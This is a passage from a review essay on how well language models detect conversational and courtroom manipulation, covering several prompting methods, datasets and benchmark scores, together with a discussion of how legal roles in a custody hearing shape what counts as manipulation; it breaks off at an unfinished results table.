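If models miss manipulation because they don't consider what the speakers want, one remedy is to make them consider it. Ma, Na and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Conversational Mental Manipulation with Intent-Aware Prompting*, tried this with GPT-4, using a version from November 2023. Their method draws on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want and intend, and it has three steps:

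1. The model reads the whole dialogue and summarises Person1's intent in one sentence.
2. It reads the whole dialogue again and does the same for Person2.
3. It receives the dialogue with both summaries and answers yes or no to whether there is manipulation.

The courtroom system *CLAIM* has a similar design. On about 875 of the MentalManip dialogues, the summaries cut the number of manipulative dialogues that GPT-4 missed from 187 to 130, while false alarms rose from 96 to 110. Accuracy went up from 68% to 73%.

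Some of that gain came from GPT-4 saying yes more often, which raises the score on a set where most correct answers are yes. Balanced accuracy, which doesn't reward this, rose only from 0.67 to 0.69. With or without the summaries, GPT-4 was about 1.9 times as likely to flag a manipulative dialogue as a non-manipulative one, so a yes was no stronger evidence of manipulation than before. A no did become stronger evidence against manipulation, because GPT-4 cleared manipulative dialogues about half as often as the others without the summaries and about a third as often with them. Ma and colleagues consider this a good tradeoff because they want to detect psychological harm early, but it would be a worse one for someone deciding whether to accuse a lawyer of misconduct.

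Ma and colleagues checked the summaries of speakers' intentions for 50 manipulative dialogues. Two people labelled who was manipulating whom, and the summaries identified the right person 82% of the time. But a summary can identify the right person and still be wrong about what that person wants. In one published example, a father turns up unannounced and tells his angry daughter that he is sorry and wants to be her dad again. GPT-4 summarised his intent as a wish to rebuild their relationship, which is what he said. If he had come for a loan, he might have said the same things, and GPT-4 would presumably have written the same summary.

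The method doesn't carry over reliably to small models. When other researchers tried it on the same film dialogues in 2025, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell from 62% to 46% because it began to miss most of the manipulation. Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy fell from 70% to 66%, although it distinguished manipulative dialogues from non-manipulative ones better than it had without the summaries, when it labeled nearly every dialogue manipulative.

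Chain-of-thought prompting is a more general remedy, but the results conflict. Ma and colleagues found that it raised GPT-4's accuracy from 68% to 70%, but their prompt told the model both to think step by step and to answer only "Yes" or "No", so it could not write out the steps. Yang and colleagues found that asking GPT-4o to reason, without showing it how, lowered its accuracy from 74% to 72%. Reasoning gave the model more opportunities to apply a mistaken idea of manipulation. In the reasons it gave, they found that it treated broken or informal speech as a sign of manipulation and tended to see manipulation in any conflict.

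GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 78% when Yang and colleagues drew on 42 examples for which two students had written out the reasoning. The reported scores imply that about 61% of the test dialogues in this setting were manipulative, against 69% in the other settings, so the accuracies are not quite comparable. But the scores also imply that GPT-4o wrongly flagged about 43% of the non-manipulative dialogues, down from nearly three quarters, and that rate doesn't depend on the mix. The examples seem to have taught it something about what people consider manipulative. Whether reasoning helps probably depends on the task, since Zheng and colleagues found that it didn't help models with cross-examinations.

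### Conversations with several speakers

Neither method was designed for conversations among more than two people. For *SELF-PERCEPT*, Khanna, Seth and colleagues (2025) collected 220 conversations among three or more contestants on the reality show *Survivor*, about half of which were labelled manipulative by five students. In the first stage of their prompting method, the model lists what each person says and does and what attitude this suggests, and looks for mismatches between words and actions. In the second, it uses the list to infer what each person really thinks, and to name any manipulation and its technique. The method is named after self-perception theory, the idea that people learn their own attitudes by observing their own behaviour. The paper's subtitle mentions introspection, but the method involves none, because the model observes other people.

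With this method, GPT-4o's accuracy at labelling the techniques rose from 27% to 42%. Its precision rose from 0.20 to 0.31, but its recall fell from 0.31 to 0.20, so it made fewer false accusations but missed more. These scores are poor. If accuracy means getting all of a conversation's labels right, a program that called every conversation non-manipulative would have scored about 48%. The published F1 of 0.37 is higher than both precision and recall, which is impossible if Khanna and colleagues averaged all three the same way, so the exact figures need some caution.

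Looking for mismatches between words and actions is a sensible way to find a hidden aim, but a transcript contains few actions. In a published example, one contestant tells another not to give up, and GPT-4o describes him as encouraging and supportive. He may well be, but contestants on *Survivor* compete for a prize, and an encouraging remark can also be a way to keep an ally. The students who labelled the techniques in the conversations worked from the same transcripts and had no access to the contestants' plans either. So in *SELF-PERCEPT*, as in intent-aware prompting, the model is asked for intentions but scored on labels.

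### Unscripted talk and synthetic speech

The drama in films and reality shows may make manipulation look different from the ordinary kind. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection via Data Augmentation*, took dialogues from automatic transcripts of unscripted web videos, such as interviews and group discussions. They used a model and a list of key phrases to pick out likely cases, which twelve trained students then labelled. The resulting dataset, ReaMent, has 5,000 dialogues, 68% of them manipulative.

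The average ReaMent dialogue is only about 80 words long. The students had to decide whether one stranger was trying to influence another for the first one's own benefit, usually without knowing who the speakers were or what happened next. The speakers in these real conversations did have intentions, but nobody asked what they were, so ReaMent is no better than the film dataset as a record of intent.

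Gao and colleagues also tested three models from 2025 zero-shot on both kinds of dialogue, and their scores seem to be the newest published for these datasets. The table shows them alongside the earlier results. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures. The film results come from different random samples of the same unanimous dialogues.

| Model | Tested | Accuracy | Manipulative dialogues caught | Other dialogues wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy |
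|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Film dialogues** | | | | | |
| Always yes | | 0.69 | 100% | 100% | 0.50 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2024 | 0.66 | 68% | 40% | 0.64 |
| GPT-4 with intent summaries | 2024 | 0.73 | 79% | 41% | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.74 | 95% | 74% | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 0.74 | 99% | 82% | 0.59 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2025 | 0.73 | 96% | 80% | 0.58 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 0.75 | 92% | 64% | 0.64 |
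| **Web video dialogues** | | | | | |
| Always yes | | 0.70 | 100% | 100% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 0.71 | 94% | 84% | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2025 | 0.71 | 94% | 85% | 0.55 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 0.63 | 71% | 57% | 0.57 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini, trained for the task | 2025 | 0.81 | 83% | 23% | 0.80 |

On the film dialogues, accuracy rose by several points between GPT-4 Turbo and the 2025 models, but balanced accuracy did not improve. The main change is that the newer models label more dialogues manipulative. On the web videos, GPT-5 Chat flagged 85% of the dialogues that people had unanimously called non-manipulative. GPT-5 Chat and Claude Haiku 4.5 were not their makers' strongest models in 2025, and much stronger ones have come out since, so these scores may not reflect what frontier models can do now. The scores do suggest that general improvements in a model don't automatically bring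 its judgments of manipulation closer to the labellers'.

Phi-3.5-Mini, a model small enough to run on a laptop, did far better once Gao and colleagues had trained it for the task. They used a larger model, Llama 3 70B, to create extra training dialogues by recombining pairs with the same label, and to write explanations of the correct labels and criticisms of wrong explanations. They trained the small model first on all of this material, then on the yes-or-no answers alone. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.80 on the web videos, well ahead of GPT-5 Chat.

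It isn't clear that this training taught Phi-3.5-Mini anything about intent. The large model already had the label when it wrote each explanation, so the explanations show how to justify a given label rather than how to infer it from the dialogue. In one published success, the dialogue ends with one speaker apparently calling the other a "stupid cow". The trained model's answer of no manipulation matched the label, but few people would accept its explanation that this was a friendly exchange in which the insult might be playful banter.

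A transcript also leaves out tone of voice, which people often use to infer a speaker's intent. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Mental Manipulation in Speech via Synthetic Multi-Speaker Dialogue*, turned MentalManip dialogues into audio, with a different synthetic voice for each character. They gave 340 of the recordings, along with four solved examples, to Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a small model that can process speech. It identified 87 of the 250 manipulative recordings (35%) and correctly judged 74 of the other 90 to be non-manipulative (82%). Nearly 80% of its correct detections were labelled either "intimidation" or "persuasion or seduction", perhaps because those techniques are the easiest to hear.

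People also struggled with the audio. Eight students relabelled 100 of the dialogues, some as text and some as audio. Their labels matched the original ones 72% of the time for text and 56% for audio. Guessing would match 50% of the time, because half of the 100 had originally been labelled manipulative.

The study by Chen and colleagues does not show that hearing people speak makes manipulation harder to detect. Software produced the voices one line at a time and had no aim in the conversation, so its tone could not reveal a speaker's intent and may well have misled the listeners. A recording of an actor who knew what the character wanted would be a better test, and a recording of a real hearing would be better still. Chen and colleagues also had no score for the same model on the same dialogues as text, so they can't say how much of its difficulty was due to the audio. The study also measured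 agreement with labels from people who had only read the scripts.

### Direct tests of reading mental states

Other studies ask models directly what a speaker believes, wants or intends, without using the word "manipulation". Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026), in *DialToM*, tested 14 models on two tasks, using real conversations from counselling, emotional support and attempts to persuade someone to give to charity. In the inference task, a model reads part of a conversation and picks which of four options best describes a speaker's belief, desire, intention, emotion, knowledge or trust. In the forecasting task, it sees a description of the speaker's state of mind instead of the conversation, and picks which of four continuations fits.

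Most models were very good at inference. On the questions about intention, Gemini 3 Pro scored 98%, and GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 both scored 96%, where guessing would score 25%. Only small models did badly, such as Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 35%. Many models did worse on the questions about trust, where GPT-4.1 scored 78%.

These scores are far higher than any in the manipulation studies, but there are several reasons to interpret them cautiously. Another model, GPT-4o, wrote all four options, and human checkers confirmed which one was correct, but nobody asked the speakers what they intended. Choosing the best of four descriptions is also easier than writing one. Most importantly, people who talk to a counsellor usually want the counsellor to understand them, and a persuader for a charity is open about wanting a donation. Manipulators, however, often have a reason to hide what they want, as the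 businesses behind the shop chatbots did.

The human scores on the inference task are not very useful as a comparison. Crowd workers scored between 24% and 32%, about what they would get by guessing. People can very likely tell what a person in a counselling session wants, and Yadav and colleagues suspect that the workers' concentration wavered over long, specialised dialogues.

Forecasting matters because knowing a speaker's intention should help predict what the speaker will do next. If the landlord's lawyer wants to find out what the tenant remembers, he will probably ask about particular rooms, but if he only wants her to sound unsure, he will probably stop as soon as she sounds that way. Most of the models did very badly at forecasting. GPT-5 scored 15% to 17%, which is worse than guessing, while Gemini 3 Pro averaged about 83%. On a sample of 20 items, a professional counsellor got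 every item right, and a second expert and Gemini 3 Pro each got 80% right.

A score below chance means that something drew the models towards particular wrong answers. The researchers had deliberately made the wrong continuations resemble the right one, and when they used wrong continuations from unrelated conversations instead, GPT-5's score on the counselling dialogues rose from 15% to 95%. So GPT-5 could match a state of mind to a topic, but not to what a person in that state of mind would say. The task is artificial, since a grader normally has the conversation, and the models' scores improved as the researchers restored the context. These results don't show that GPT-5 is unable to use what it infers about people, but a model's fluent description of a speaker's intention is not enough evidence that it can.

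### Why a good persuader need not understand minds

Language models can change people's minds, and doing so seems to require understanding what the listener believes and wants. If so, one might expect a model that persuades well to also be good at recognizing what other persuaders are trying to do.

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces a game, MindGames, that can test the first part of this argument. A persuader has to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The persuader knows how each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI models, the speed of their development and public trust in them, which makes nine facts in all. The target knows only some of these facts and has its own preferences about the three things.

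Suppose the persuader wants proposal A, and the target likes safety, fast development and public trust and currently prefers C. The persuader can win by revealing that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety. But if the persuader also reveals that B speeds up development and increases trust, the target will switch to B. The persuader therefore has to choose which facts to reveal and which to withhold based on what the target knows and values. In one version of the game the persuader can see this information on the screen, and in the other the persuader has to ask for it.

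The target was a simple program that answered questions truthfully, never volunteered anything, and always chose the proposal that best fitted its values and information, so charm and eloquence had no effect. When players could see the program's values and information, OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of the games and people won 22%. When these were hidden, people won 29% and o1-preview won about 18%, which was not reliably better than chance. The model tended to start by stating facts, about 2.3 in its opening message compared with 0.5 for people, and it asked fewer questions.

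In a follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the game with the newer o3, then replaced the program with human targets. In one experiment, the targets played a role with assigned values and earned a bonus for choosing correctly.

| Persuader | Program as target, values visible | Program as target, values hidden | Person as target, values hidden |
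|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 65% | 6% | 51% |
| People | 22% | 29% | 34% |

When o3 had to find out what the target wanted, it won only 6% of its games against the program. Against people in the same position it won 51%, more than the human persuaders did. In a further experiment the targets went by their own values, and o3 again did better than the human persuaders. Its lead was statistically significant only when it could see the target's state of mind, so these results don't prove that it is the better persuader when it can't. The model's understanding of its targets is unlikely to have improved between the 6% and 51% results, so much of its success against people must have come from something else.

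A persuader can succeed with human targets in several other ways. People respond to confidence and good phrasing, and they may mention what they care about without being asked. They also make mistakes. In 182 of the 413 games with human targets, the target failed to pick the best option for the assigned values even before the persuader had said anything, so Moore and colleagues had to leave those games out. A persuader can do well with people by giving everyone good general arguments, without any model of their minds.

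A model that loses the hidden game may still understand minds. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that o3 might have had trouble planning over several turns or dealing with a partner that reveals so little. In the 2025 study, o1-preview won 80% of a small set of hidden games when the rules made it choose explicitly, at each turn, between asking a question and revealing a fact, so it could evidently use the answers once it was prompted to ask for them.

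Results are more favourable on a different kind of task. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked models to give characters particular beliefs without talking to them, by moving people and objects between rooms. To make Olivia wrongly believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen, for instance, a model can let her see it there and then move it after she leaves. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of these tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants, although its results varied more than theirs across settings. Rhetoric can't help with these tasks, so GPT-5 must have kept track, in some way, of what each character had seen. But the characters are much simpler than anyone in a courtroom, because they believe whatever they observe and have no aims of their own.

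A model given the transcript of the deposit hearing is playing a version of the hidden game in which it can't ask the lawyer why he mentioned the newborn, or the tenant how well she remembers the walls. The games suggest that models use such information well when they have it, so telling a grader what is known about the speakers may help more than asking it to think harder about their words.

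## How the roles of judge, lawyer and litigant change what counts as manipulation

In an invented custody hearing, a mother is testifying. She wants to take a job in another state and bring her nine-year-old son, but his father wants him to stay. Someone asks her, "You want what is best for your child, don't you?"

Any parent would answer yes, but the question's purpose depends on who asks it. The father's lawyer probably wants the mother to go on to admit that the boy needs both parents nearby. If the judge asks it, it can sound like a hint about the ruling. The father may be pleading with her or trying to make her feel guilty, and her own lawyer may be giving her a chance to come across as a good mother. These differences come from the speakers' roles, meaning their institutional positions and the powers, duties and permissions that go with them.

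| Speaker | Power | Duty | Likely goal | Target | What the listener can expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Father's lawyer, cross-examining | Chooses the questions and can press for a yes or no | To the father, within the rules | An admission that helps the father | The judge | A partisan question with some basis |
| Judge | Decides the case and can order her to answer | To be impartial and hear both sides | To learn her plans, or to get the parents to settle | The mother | No stake in the answer |
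| Father, in the corridor | None in law, though perhaps a lot as a co-parent | No professional duty | To make her give up the move | The mother | Self-interest, perhaps mixed with real concern for the boy |
| Her own lawyer, questioning her on the stand | Guides her testimony | To her, within the rules | A good impression | The judge | For the mother, loyalty; for the judge, testimony in her own words |

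### The rules behind these expectations

State courts hear custody cases, and their rules of evidence often follow the federal ones. A leading question suggests its own answer, as the sentence about the child does. Federal Rule of Evidence 611 ordinarily allows leading questions on cross-examination, but on direct examination, when lawyers question their own side's witnesses, they should lead only as necessary to develop the testimony. So the father's lawyer may ask the mother this question, but her own lawyer ordinarily may not.

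According to *§ 20.08 Key Points*, part of a treatise on evidence law, the ban on leading questions in direct examination rests on an assumption that witnesses are especially open to suggestion from the side that called them. The assumption fails when a party calls a witness from the opposing side. *§ 20.03 Leading Questions*, from the same treatise, gives the example of a patient who sues a doctor and calls the doctor as a witness. The doctor's own lawyer then cross-examines the doctor, but should not ask leading questions. The drafters of Rule 611, whose notes appear in Justia's *Rule 611* (2010), described this as cross-examination "in form only and not in fact". A model grader that knew only that the passage was cross-examination would wrongly treat leading questions in it as acceptable.

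Jurisdictions also differ on what a cross-examiner may ask about. Federal courts usually limit questions to credibility and the subjects raised in direct examination, though a judge can allow others. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Rule 611. Mode and order of interrogation and presentation* allows questions on anything relevant to any issue in the case. So a question about the mother's finances could be barred in one court and routine in another.

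Under Rule 611, judges should also protect witnesses from "harassment or undue embarrassment". The drafters' notes cite a 1931 Supreme Court case, *Alford v. United States*, under which a judge should stop improper questions that a lawyer asks "merely to harass, annoy or humiliate", but need not stop an attempt to discredit the witness. Because of the word "merely", the decision depends on the lawyer's purpose, so the judge has to infer intent much as a model grader would. The notes list factors to consider, such as how important the testimony is and whether the question bears on credibility. A reader who knows the case can check most of these without guessing the lawyer's intent.

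The lack of an objection is weaker evidence that a question was proper, because lawyers have little to gain on appeal from objecting. The drafters remark that appeal courts have been almost totally unwilling to overturn a decision because of improper leading questions.

Lawyers also have professional duties. Most states base their rules for lawyers on the American Bar Association's (ABA) model rules, according to ABA Journal's *Rules of the Game*. Kansas Courts' *Rule 3.4*, which follows the ABA rule of the same number, forbids a lawyer at trial to allude to anything that admissible evidence won't support, or to give a personal opinion of a witness's credibility. The father's lawyer can't tell the judge that he thinks the mother is lying, but he can ask in a doubtful tone whether she wants what is best for her child, because the question doesn't state an opinion.

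The ABA's Rule 4.1 covers negotiation. Missouri Courts' *Truthfulness in Statements to Others* (1985) words it as a ban on knowingly making "a false statement of material fact or law to a third person". A comment in Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* adds that, by convention, negotiators don't ordinarily treat a party's stated intentions about an acceptable settlement as material fact. So the father's lawyer may be making an acceptable bluff if he says in the corridor that his client will never agree to the move, but he breaks the rule if he falsely says that the boy's school has reported problems at the mother's home. *A Reminder About Ethics in Negotiations* criticises the comment for giving few examples and no method for separating fact from opinion. The sentence about the child contains nothing false, so Rule 4.1 does little to stop a lawyer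 from using that sentence to make the mother feel guilty.

Judges have different limits. Rule 2.6 of the ABA's Model Code of Judicial Conduct, which the Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 5-302.6. Ensuring the right to be heard* follows, lets a judge encourage settlement but not act "in a manner that coerces any party into settlement". According to a comment in *Ohio Jud. Cond. R. 2.6*, identical to the ABA's, what a judge learns in settlement talks could influence the judge's decisions at trial. A mother who hears the sentence from the judge just after refusing a settlement may reasonably worry that her refusal will count against her. But the judge may only want to know how she has thought about the move, and Federal Rule 614 allows judges to question witnesses.

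Georgia's commentary bases the limit on how the listener feels. Under *Ga. Code. Jud. Cond. 2.6*, parties should not "feel coerced" into giving up their right to a decision by the court, so a judge who meant only to help could still fall short. Georgia also requires judges to put fairness and patience ahead of speed, which would count against the judge in the deposit hearing who hurried the tenant by mentioning eleven more cases.

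The father has the fewest rules to follow. He must tell the truth if he testifies, but the professional rules for lawyers don't apply to him, even if he has no lawyer and cross-examines the mother himself. In that case, he can ask her leading questions, as a lawyer could.

### How a question controls its answer

The father's lawyer could have asked, "What do you want for your son?" and the mother could have talked about schools, grandparents or her new salary. "Do you want what is best for him?" would have limited her to yes or no. In the version ending with "don't you?", the lawyer supplies the answer and asks her to confirm it. No parent can comfortably say no, so the court learns almost nothing from her yes.

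But the lawyer can use her yes in his next questions. He might continue, "And it's good for a boy to see his father every week, isn't it?" and then, "So moving him 600 miles away isn't what is best for him, is it?" The first two answers are easy to give, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them, because something can be good for a child without being best for him overall. The mother would have to give a longer answer to point this out, and she might look evasive. A grader that scored each question separately could easily miss this, since any pressure or trickery comes from the sequence.

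Questions can also take something for granted. Zheng and colleagues reproduce an exchange from a 1994 murder trial in which a prosecutor asks a defence expert on police coercion how many states and courts "have refused to accept" him as an expert, which presupposes that some have. The expert replies that no state ever has. When the prosecutor asks again about courts, he describes one case in which a line of related testimony was rejected. He was confident enough to correct the question before answering it, but a nervous parent might not be.

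A speaker's role doesn't determine how they will use these tools. *Manipulation Involving the Speaker’s Interpersonal Attitudes in the English-Language Judicial Discourse* (Konovalenko and Kashirskaia, 2022) relates speakers' manipulative tactics in recordings of American court sessions to their attitudes towards other people. If attitude matters in this way, two lawyers with the same role and permissions may treat a witness quite differently.

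### Whether a role changes the act or only the permission

There are three main positions on what a speaker's role changes. On the expectation view, the role can change whether an act is manipulative. On the permission view, it changes only whether the speaker is allowed to manipulate. On the understanding view, what matters is whether the target understands the role.

The argument for the expectation view has two premises:

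1. Whether an influence is manipulative depends partly on whether it exploits or departs from what the target is warranted in expecting of the speaker.
2. A speaker's role helps to determine what the target is warranted in expecting.
3. So the same words can be manipulative from a speaker in one role and not from a speaker in another.

Some philosophers' accounts support the first premise. Cohen's, for example, counts a departure from what people would expect in the situation as one mark of manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Patricia Greenspan holds that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of the relationship between the two people. Because her claim is about when manipulation is wrong, it fits the permission view at least as well as it fits the first premise.

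An obvious objection to the first premise is that people can be manipulated in ways they expect. Parents expect teenagers to nag, and nagging still seems manipulative. A defender can reply that "warranted" refers to what the target is entitled to, which may differ from what she expects. If the father's lawyer tried to humiliate the mother at the last hearing, she may expect him to try again, but Rule 611 entitles her to better treatment.

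The problem with that reply is that it makes manipulation depend on entitlement. An assessor then has to decide what the speaker was permitted to do before deciding whether it was manipulative, so the label no longer gives an independent reason to object. Allen Wood opposes building wrongness into the definition of manipulation for a similar reason. He wants the word to refer to objective facts about a situation, which can then be grounds for condemning it.

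The same conclusion can be reached without settling the question of entitlement, because a role changes facts that matter on several accounts of manipulation. The judge's question puts more pressure on the mother than the father's lawyer's does, because the judge will decide where her son lives. Her own lawyer can hide a motive from her more easily than the father's lawyer can, because she trusts her own lawyer. If her lawyer wanted to finish the case quickly and used the sentence in a private meeting to talk her into settling, she might never suspect his motive. So someone who defines manipulation as pressure on a weakness, or as hidden influence, can accept that the same words may be manipulative from one speaker and not from another.

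The second premise is true but imprecise. Written rules give people some idea of what to expect, but they vary between states and leave a lot to the judge's discretion or unwritten convention. The conclusion is also modest, because a question the rules permit can still exploit a weakness, as the landlord's lawyer may have done with the tenant's exhaustion.

Hope Todd's account of negotiation in a D.C. Bar column fits the permission view. Todd writes that negotiation often involves "some level of deception" and that Rule 4.1 "permits a degree of guile". On this description, lawyers who bluff do deceive people, but their role makes it acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar position on games, that misdirecting an opponent is still trickery but isn't wrong at all.

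The comment to Rule 4.1 suggests that negotiating conventions change what a lawyer's words communicate, rather than permit the lawyer to deceive. If both negotiators know that "my client will never agree" is an opening position, neither takes it as a statement of fact, so it doesn't deceive anyone. But a listener who doesn't know the convention may believe the bluff and give up something she could have kept. The lawyer's role and permission are the same in both cases, so neither can explain why only the second listener is deceived.

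The understanding view explains this easily, and the target's knowledge does matter. But knowledge doesn't rule out manipulation, because people can give in to a guilt trip they see through. A misunderstanding doesn't prove manipulation either. If the mother mistakes the father's lawyer for a court official and he asks her for directions to the courtroom, he hasn't manipulated her. A misunderstanding matters when the influence works partly because of it and the speaker relies on it or doesn't care whether it exists.

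These views can be combined. A role affects whether an act counts as manipulation if it changes the pressure, trust or meaning involved. Otherwise, it affects only whether the act is permitted.

### A parent without a lawyer

In many family cases, a parent has no lawyer and doesn't know the rules. This is a problem for the second premise, because it isn't obvious what such a parent is warranted in expecting. If that depends only on the written rules, her ignorance is irrelevant. But if it depends on what a reasonable person in her position would think, she may be warranted in expecting things the rules don't provide.

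The professional rules support the second reading. A comment in Kansas Courts' *Rule 4.3 Dealing with Unrepresented Person* says that someone inexperienced in legal matters might assume a lawyer is disinterested even when the lawyer represents a client. A lawyer who knows or reasonably should know of such a misunderstanding must make reasonable efforts to correct it. The Nebraska Judicial Branch version adds that lawyers will typically need to identify their client and, where necessary, explain that the client's interests are opposed to the other person's. The D.C. Bar version tells lawyers to take great care not to exploit the assumption that they are disinterested.

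Suppose the father's lawyer approaches the mother in the corridor with a draft agreement and says, "You want what is best for your child, don't you? Then this is the sensible thing to sign." If she thinks he works for the court, his words will sound like neutral advice. If he realises this and doesn't correct her, he is using her mistake to influence her, which is manipulation on most accounts. If he said the same thing to an experienced lawyer acting for her, it would be an ordinary sales pitch. The expectation view fits these cases only if the relevant role is the one the target reasonably believes the speaker has.

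The hearing itself is less clear. After a few questions, the mother will probably realise that the lawyer is against her. But she may not know that she can object, or that she may get a chance to explain her answers later. If the lawyer says, "Just yes or no, please," she may take it as an order, although only the judge can give one. One way to assess the lawyer is to ask whether he would have said the same thing to a witness whose lawyer was ready to object. If not, he was probably counting on her ignorance.

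A judge can reduce the problem by explaining the procedure, but an assessor shouldn't assume that this happened. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Rule 2.6 Ensuring the right to be heard* (2015) lets judges make reasonable efforts to help people without lawyers be fairly heard. The Washington Environmental and Land Use Hearings Office's *Code of Judicial Conduct, Canon 2, Rules 2.2 and 2.6* (2024) allows reasonable accommodations that don't give an unfair advantage, but doesn't require any particular one. The Self-Represented Litigation Network's *Model Code of Judicial Conduct Provisions on Self-Represented Litigation* (2013) records that the national conferences of state chief justices and court administrators passed a resolution in 2012 supporting an expansion of the ABA's judicial code to mention people without lawyers.

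Inexperience also affects how an assessor should interpret the mother's answers. If she responds to a question about money by crying about her son, she may be trying to win the judge's sympathy, or she may not know which facts matter legally. People with little power do sometimes manipulate those with more, and Greenspan notes an argument that this can be excusable when they can't pursue their aims openly. But a grader that expected a lay litigant to answer as precisely as a lawyer would mistake confusion for manipulation.

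### When the jury is the target

Judges usually decide custody cases without a jury. If the mother were instead suing a playground company over her son's broken arm, the company's lawyer might ask her the same question in front of jurors. Even if she knew exactly what he was doing, he could still be manipulating the jurors, who are the people he is trying to influence.

Speakers can manipulate one person by acting on another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Rudinow's example of a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward and pretends to a police officer that he is about to kill himself. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but hospital rules force her to admit him at the officer's request. The man has tricked the officer and outmanoeuvred the psychiatrist. In court, a lawyer might upset the mother so that the jurors see an unstable woman. The lawyer could be both pressuring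 her and trying to trick the jurors, so a form that records only one victim would miss part of what happened.

Jurors know that the company's lawyer is on the company's side, but they may also assume that he has a reason for what he asks. If he goes on to ask, "Even when you're on your phone at the playground?" some of them will suspect that she was on her phone, whatever she answers. Rule 3.4 makes their assumption reasonable, because it forbids lawyers to allude to things that the evidence won't support. It also makes a baseless question more effective, because jurors have grounds to trust that the lawyer isn't making things up. On the expectation view, that is why asking about the phone without any basis is manipulative. A transcript may not show whether the lawyer had a basis, but a phone record in the case file might.

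The same question from the judge would carry more weight with jurors, who expect the judge to be neutral. Under Rule 614, a party may wait until the jury is out of the room to object to a judge's question, presumably so that lawyers don't have to challenge the judge in front of the jurors.

It is hard to find out afterwards what influenced the jurors, because Rule 606 bars them from testifying, when a court reviews the validity of a verdict, about how anything affected their votes. The rule has exceptions for outside influence and for prejudicial information that improperly reached the jurors, but a lawyer's question in open court would not normally fall under either. Concern about lawyers' influence on jurors dates back to at least the 1980s. Sheshanarayana and colleagues cite Vinson (1982) on how lawyers can influence jurors psychologically and Gold (1987) on remedies such as training judges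 in psychology.

### What an assessor needs to know about roles

A transcript with the speakers' job titles leaves out much of this. At a minimum, an assessor of courtroom speech should have:

- **The court and the stage of the case.** The rules on scope and leading questions depend on the jurisdiction and on whether the exchange is direct examination, cross-examination or a settlement discussion.
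- **The real sides.** This includes who called the witness and whose interests she shares.
- **The speaker's power and duties.** A person who can decide the case exerts pressure that others can't, and a lawyer has duties that a parent doesn't.
- **The target.** The assessor has to know whether a judge or a jury will decide, and whether jurors were in the room.
- **The listener's understanding.** It matters whether she had a lawyer, what anyone had told her about the speaker's role, and what the speaker knew about any confusion.
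- **The basis for the question.** This usually has to come from the evidence in the case.

Sheshanarayana and colleagues replaced speakers' names in their courtroom dataset with labels for the plaintiff, the defendant, a lawyer for each, and the judge. This removes some sources of bias, but the labels don't cover witnesses who aren't parties or show whether a parent facing a lawyer has a lawyer of her own.

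A short note above the transcript could supply most of what is missing. For the custody case it might read, "This is a hearing in a state family court, without a jury. The father's lawyer is cross-examining the mother. She has no lawyer, and the judge has told her that she may explain her answers afterwards." The assessor should decide separately whether the speaker manipulated someone and whether the rules permitted what the speaker did. For instance, a judge who makes an open threat breaks the rule against coercing a settlement, but the threat is not manipulation.

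## How models have done on labelled courtroom conversations

LegalCon, the dataset behind *CLAIM*, contains 1,063 courtroom conversations. Most are around 1,000 words long, far longer than the dialogues in the web-video dataset. Sheshanarayana and colleagues took many of the conversations from Oyez, an online archive of US Supreme Court recordings and transcripts. Others come from the television programmes *Paternity Court*, *Support Court with Judge Vonda B.* and *The People's Court*, which are staged but feature judges and legal professionals.

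The four researchers labelled the conversations in LegalCon themselves because language models did it badly, though they still drew on models' inferences. They judged 663 conversations (62%) manipulative and 400 not. Their agreement was far from perfect, and they tried to keep only conversations on which most of them agreed, so LegalCon probably has a smaller share of borderline conversations than real courtrooms do.

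### How CLAIM works

CLAIM starts with an intent stage, which the researchers modelled on intent-aware prompting. Mistral 7B, a small open model from 2023, reads the conversation and sums up what the plaintiff and the defendant each want. The conversation and the summaries then go to four "agents", which are copies of one model with different instructions:

1. The detector answers yes or no to whether there is manipulation.
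2. The analyser names the primary manipulator and picks that person's techniques from the list of 11.
3. The evidence agent checks the analyser's answer against the conversation and corrects it if necessary.
4. The meta agent combines the results into a final set of labels.

All four agents use a version of Mistral 7B fine-tuned on LegalCon. The researchers used 70% of the conversations for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing.

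The intent summaries can be fairly uninformative. In one published example, a woman is suing over training and unpaid work. CLAIM summarizes her intent as wanting every penny of the $3,375 she is owed, and the defendant's intent as a $5,000 counterclaim. These are the parties' legal claims, which would be the same whether or not they argued honestly. The summaries also cover only the parties, so they are poorly suited to Supreme Court arguments, where only lawyers and justices speak.

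Despite its name, the evidence agent doesn't quote the lines that support an accusation, because its prompt limits it to replying with updated labels. In the training dispute, it repeated the analyser's answer word for word. A lawyer who wanted to contest the label would have no quoted lines to respond to.

### Detecting manipulation

A program that labelled every conversation in LegalCon manipulative would have an accuracy of 0.62. Its accuracy on the test set would be slightly lower, at 0.609, if that set has 156 conversations, 95 of them manipulative, as all the published scores fit. The table gives the results, with the middle three columns calculated from the published precision and recall.

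| System | Detection accuracy | Manipulative conversations caught | Others wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy at naming the manipulator | Overlap on techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
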